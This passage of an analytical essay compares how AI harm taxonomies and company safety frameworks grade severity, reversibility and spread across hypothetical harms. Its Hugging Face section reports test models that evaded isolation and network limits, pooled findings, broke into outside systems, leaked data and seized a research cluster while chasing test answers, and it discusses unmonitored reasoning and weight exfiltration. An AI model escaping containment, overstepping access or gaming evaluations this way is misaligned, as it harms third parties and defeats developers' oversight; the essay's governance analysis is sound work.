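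| Published weights | A developer publishes a model that can help novices make known biological weapons, and nobody has misused it yet | None on the number of copies | No |
| Seizure of power | A small group uses AI to take over a country and rules it for decades, killing 20 people | The country's population | Not for decades |

### What each scheme calls them

Four of the schemes describe harms or assess their effects. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's procedure, produces no overall grade, so its column gives only the rating a team would probably enter for reversibility. The last column gives the highest score on the MIT severity scale.

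| Harm | HUDERIA | International AI Safety Report | MIT Repository | MIT Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | High if repaid | Malicious use | Fraud and scams | 3 |
| Chemical attack | None for the dead | Malicious use | Weapons and cyberattacks | 4 |
| Engineered pathogen | None for the dead | Malicious use | Weapons and cyberattacks | 5 |
| Power failure | High | Malfunction | System failures | 4 |
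| Self-spreading malware | High with backups | Malicious use | Weapons and cyberattacks | 4 or 5 |
| Hugging Face breach | Mostly high | Malfunction | System failures | Perhaps 3 |
| Published weights | Depends on later use | Outside the eight risks | Depends on the source's wording | No score yet |
| Seizure of power | Low | Partly covered, as manipulation | Power centralisation | 5 |

The other four create legal duties or tell a developer when to add safeguards.

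| Harm | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | Developer decides | Below the floor | Not tracked | Not covered |
| Chemical attack | Specified risk | Catastrophic | High | Known weapons |
| Engineered pathogen | Specified risk | Catastrophic | Critical | New weapons |
| Power failure | Developer decides | Cause not listed | Not tracked | Not covered |
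| Self-spreading malware | Specified risk | Not covered, because people direct the model | High or Critical | No cyber threshold |
| Hugging Face breach | Specified risk | Far below the floor | Capability tracked, harm far below the floor | Closest to sabotage |
| Published weights | No separate rule | Counts only through the harm it could lead to | Safeguards due before release | Safeguards due for the model |
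| Seizure of power | Developer decides | Below the floor | Not tracked | No threshold |

A capability tier can apply even when the harm falls below the developer's own threshold for severe harm. The chemical attack kills 200 people, far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition, but the model still counts as High because it helps novices make a known weapon.

The malware costs 20 times California's floor, and nothing in its design stops it from spreading. The law still excludes it because people direct the model, though the same attack by an unsupervised model would qualify. That distinction may be a fair way to decide what a developer should answer for, but it doesn't measure how bad the attack is. Anthropic's policy omits the malware because it no longer refers to cyber operations. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company removed those references in February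 2026 without explaining why, and suggest that it may now consider such risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

On the MIT severity scale, the malware's cost falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5. The power failure gets a 4 because it cost $3 billion, the same level the chemical attack gets for its deaths, even though engineers restored the power within a week.

Recovery does make a difference under the EU's AI Act and the OECD's definitions. Neither would count the power failure as a serious incident on infrastructure grounds, because engineers could reverse it.

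The schemes differ most on the seizure of power. It gets the top score on the MIT scale, where it is listed as authoritarian lock-in, but meets neither the American minimums nor OpenAI's criteria. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk could cover the takeover of a large country, but the company has set no capability threshold for it.

### The nerve agent and the virus

The chemical attack and the engineered pathogen are the hardest test of the schemes, because both are deadly weapons that a model helped to make, but only the pathogen spreads from person to person.

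| Scheme | Does reversibility affect the label? | Does a cap affect it? | Are the two attacks told apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Yes, as a separate variable | No | By the number of people affected |
| International AI Safety Report | Only for loss of control | No | No |
| MIT Repository | No | No | No |
| MIT Incident Tracker | Only for environmental damage | No | By the number of deaths |
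| EU Code of Practice | Slightly, for borderline risks | Slightly, through chain reactions | No |
| California and New York | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, in choosing what to track | No | By novelty |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, for sabotage | No | By novelty and size |

Four schemes label the attacks differently, but none does so because the virus spreads. Suppose instead that an expert designed a new nerve agent with one model's help, and a novice obtained smallpox with another's. OpenAI could rate the first model Critical and the second only High, although smallpox could kill far more people.

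Anthropic would avoid that reversal, because its threshold for new weapons also requires consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which an attack on one station could not have. But smallpox would also miss that threshold, because it is not new. Anthropic would therefore treat both as attacks with known weapons and grade them the same.

An early death count can understate the severity of a harm that is still spreading. Two weeks after the release of the virus, 40 people might have died, which scores 3 on the MIT scale. The nerve agent, with 200 deaths, would score 4. Someone who used these scores to set priorities would respond to the nerve agent first, even though that attack was over and the virus was still spreading. A HUDERIA team could do better if it thought to forecast how many people the virus would reach.

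### The damage at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, pooled their discoveries and began looking outside for answers to problems they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another were among those 198.

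The models entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July without being told to, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the hack, said that whenever the models tried a destructive command on its cloud services, they only simulated it. The models gained nothing. Many already had the correct answer and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them.

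Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It published a longer report on 27 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a detailed summary, the models reached five customer datasets and gained permission to make some changes, but no unauthorised software change reached users. Hugging Face found no bulk copying from its databases, although a search of the available logs cannot prove that no data was taken.

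The two companies' accounts did not match at first. OpenAI said its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* points out that, according to the later report, network restrictions kept the models out of the main database and they reached a smaller internal one.

Hugging Face repaired most of the damage by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, which is harder to undo because deleting the dataset could not remove any copies people had already downloaded. The models also broke into four accounts on other online services and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

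### How the breach compares with the severity floors

Nobody died, and neither company's account gives a cost for the breach. If the investigation and repairs cost $10 million, that would be 1% of the $1 billion floor in California's law. It would be 0.005% of OpenAI's floor for severe harm, if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. On the MIT scale it would score 3, the same as the Arup fraud. A cost ten times higher would still be far below both floors.

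California might have required a report anyway. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI or simply went unnoticed.

The breach was also bounded because the models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests, which it started to do on 19 July. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a model copied its own weights elsewhere. If one had, ending the tests might not have ended the incident, yet the cost in the first week could still have been the same.

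### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the breach and the separate evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The order of events suggests that the breach mattered a great deal. OpenAI wrote that immediately after the breach, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 7 August. In September, OpenAI also linked the two-week training pause directly to the breach, saying it had used the time to secure its training systems.

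No severity floor required this, and neither did GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards only before release. OpenAI acted because the breach showed it could not reliably contain or monitor its own models. An internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, more than seven weeks before a security alert on 19 July led to a full investigation. When the models' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers handling it did not know what that team had seen. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that the monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

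The size of the loss is also a poor predictor of the damage from the next breach, because it depended on the models' aim, which was to find test answers. A model with another aim, or a criminal directing one, might have used similar access to alter software that many other companies rely on.

The breach was a nearly ideal opportunity to learn, because it did little lasting damage and produced a lot of information. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The company now monitors all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitored work needs about 20% more computing power as a result. A company would be unlikely to accept that increase because of a $10 million loss alone.

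American legislators also considered more than the damage done. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the breach as an example. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### What comparative studies have found

Researchers who compare safety frameworks have mostly examined whether companies follow good risk management practice, not how they grade harm. METR's review of twelve companies' policies quotes and compares their provisions on matters such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards for release and conditions for halting work, but does not score them. The elements the policies share include neither a severity scale nor a test of reversibility. This fits the labels in the tables, where companies agree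 much more on watching for dangerous capabilities than on what makes a harm catastrophic.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores range from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practices from all twelve frameworks would still score only 52%.

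Stelling and co-authors' most relevant finding for severity is that companies generally do not set quantitative risk tolerances. Such a tolerance limits the probability of a harm of a given size, for example to a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an event that kills over 1,000 people. OpenAI's floor for severe harm specifies the size but not the probability. Stelling and co-authors also found that companies generally do not search systematically for unknown risks or specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

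These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. They also do not measure whether a policy distinguishes bounded harms from harms that can keep growing. A company could set the tolerance in the example and still treat a chemical explosion that kills 1,001 people the same as a virus that has killed 1,001 people so far.

Williams and Freund compare successive versions of Anthropic's policy and show how quickly such comparisons go out of date. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated new from known chemical and biological weapons, added a category for sabotage and removed nuclear and radiological risks. It also dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change as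 more honest, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

The change matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face because Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reported. At the sabotage threshold, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. Anthropic's leaders would use their own judgement to decide whether to stop training after a breach, as OpenAI's leaders did.

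### Do the schemes need the distinction?

Defenders of the schemes can say that people use taxonomies to avoid overlooking a kind of harm, that companies use frameworks to make themselves act in time, and that neither is meant to separate bounded from unbounded harm. An auditor can check that a company has considered both nerve agents and viruses without knowing which one spreads, and a company that blocks help with both has already done the most important thing.

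The deepfake fraud and the power failure don't need a note about the cap on losses. Everyone involved already knows roughly where the loss stops, and banks and engineers have long experience of recovering from similar events. A note would become useful only if automated fraud grew so fast that the cap on each theft no longer limited the total.

The difference between the chemical attack and the engineered pathogen matters because a company has to decide how often its safeguards may fail. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to get help with each weapon, the safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts, and each failure leads to an attack. The expected number of deaths is 20 for the nerve agent and one million for the pathogen. Reducing expected deaths from the pathogen to 20 would require safeguards that fail only once in 500 million attempts. A company that gives both weapons the same label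 can easily set the same permitted failure rate for both.

For the malware, the distinction would help a company decide how fast to react, since a worm can reach most vulnerable machines before anyone can respond to the first alert. But this harm is mostly reversible where people keep backups, so a rule that treated every spreading harm like a pandemic would require too much effort here. Some of that effort would do more good if hospitals used it to test their backups.

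The Hugging Face breach gives the defenders some support, because OpenAI acted within days without classifying the harm as bounded or unbounded. However, it acted outside its own thresholds, so its framework did not trigger the first pause. A rule requiring a halt whenever a model escapes a test, whatever the damage, would have triggered it. Officials deciding how urgently to respond would also want to know whether the model's weights had left the developer's computers. The EU's Code comes closest to addressing this, because its five-day reporting limit covers a model that copies its own weights out.

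When a developer considers publishing a dangerous model's weights, a framework has only one chance to prevent harm. Capability tiers apply before release, but if people later discover that the model can do more than its tests showed, raising its tier doesn't affect the copies they already have. A developer therefore needs a wider safety margin for publishing weights than for an ordinary release, but the model's tier is the same for both.

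Seizure of power raises the problem of recovery more than the problem of caps. The taxonomies cover it, so the defence works for them. The frameworks fail by the defenders' own standard, because they exist to trigger action and trigger none here. Companies could reasonably reply that governments should deal with coups, but a government that has just been overthrown can't, and its successor wouldn't want to.
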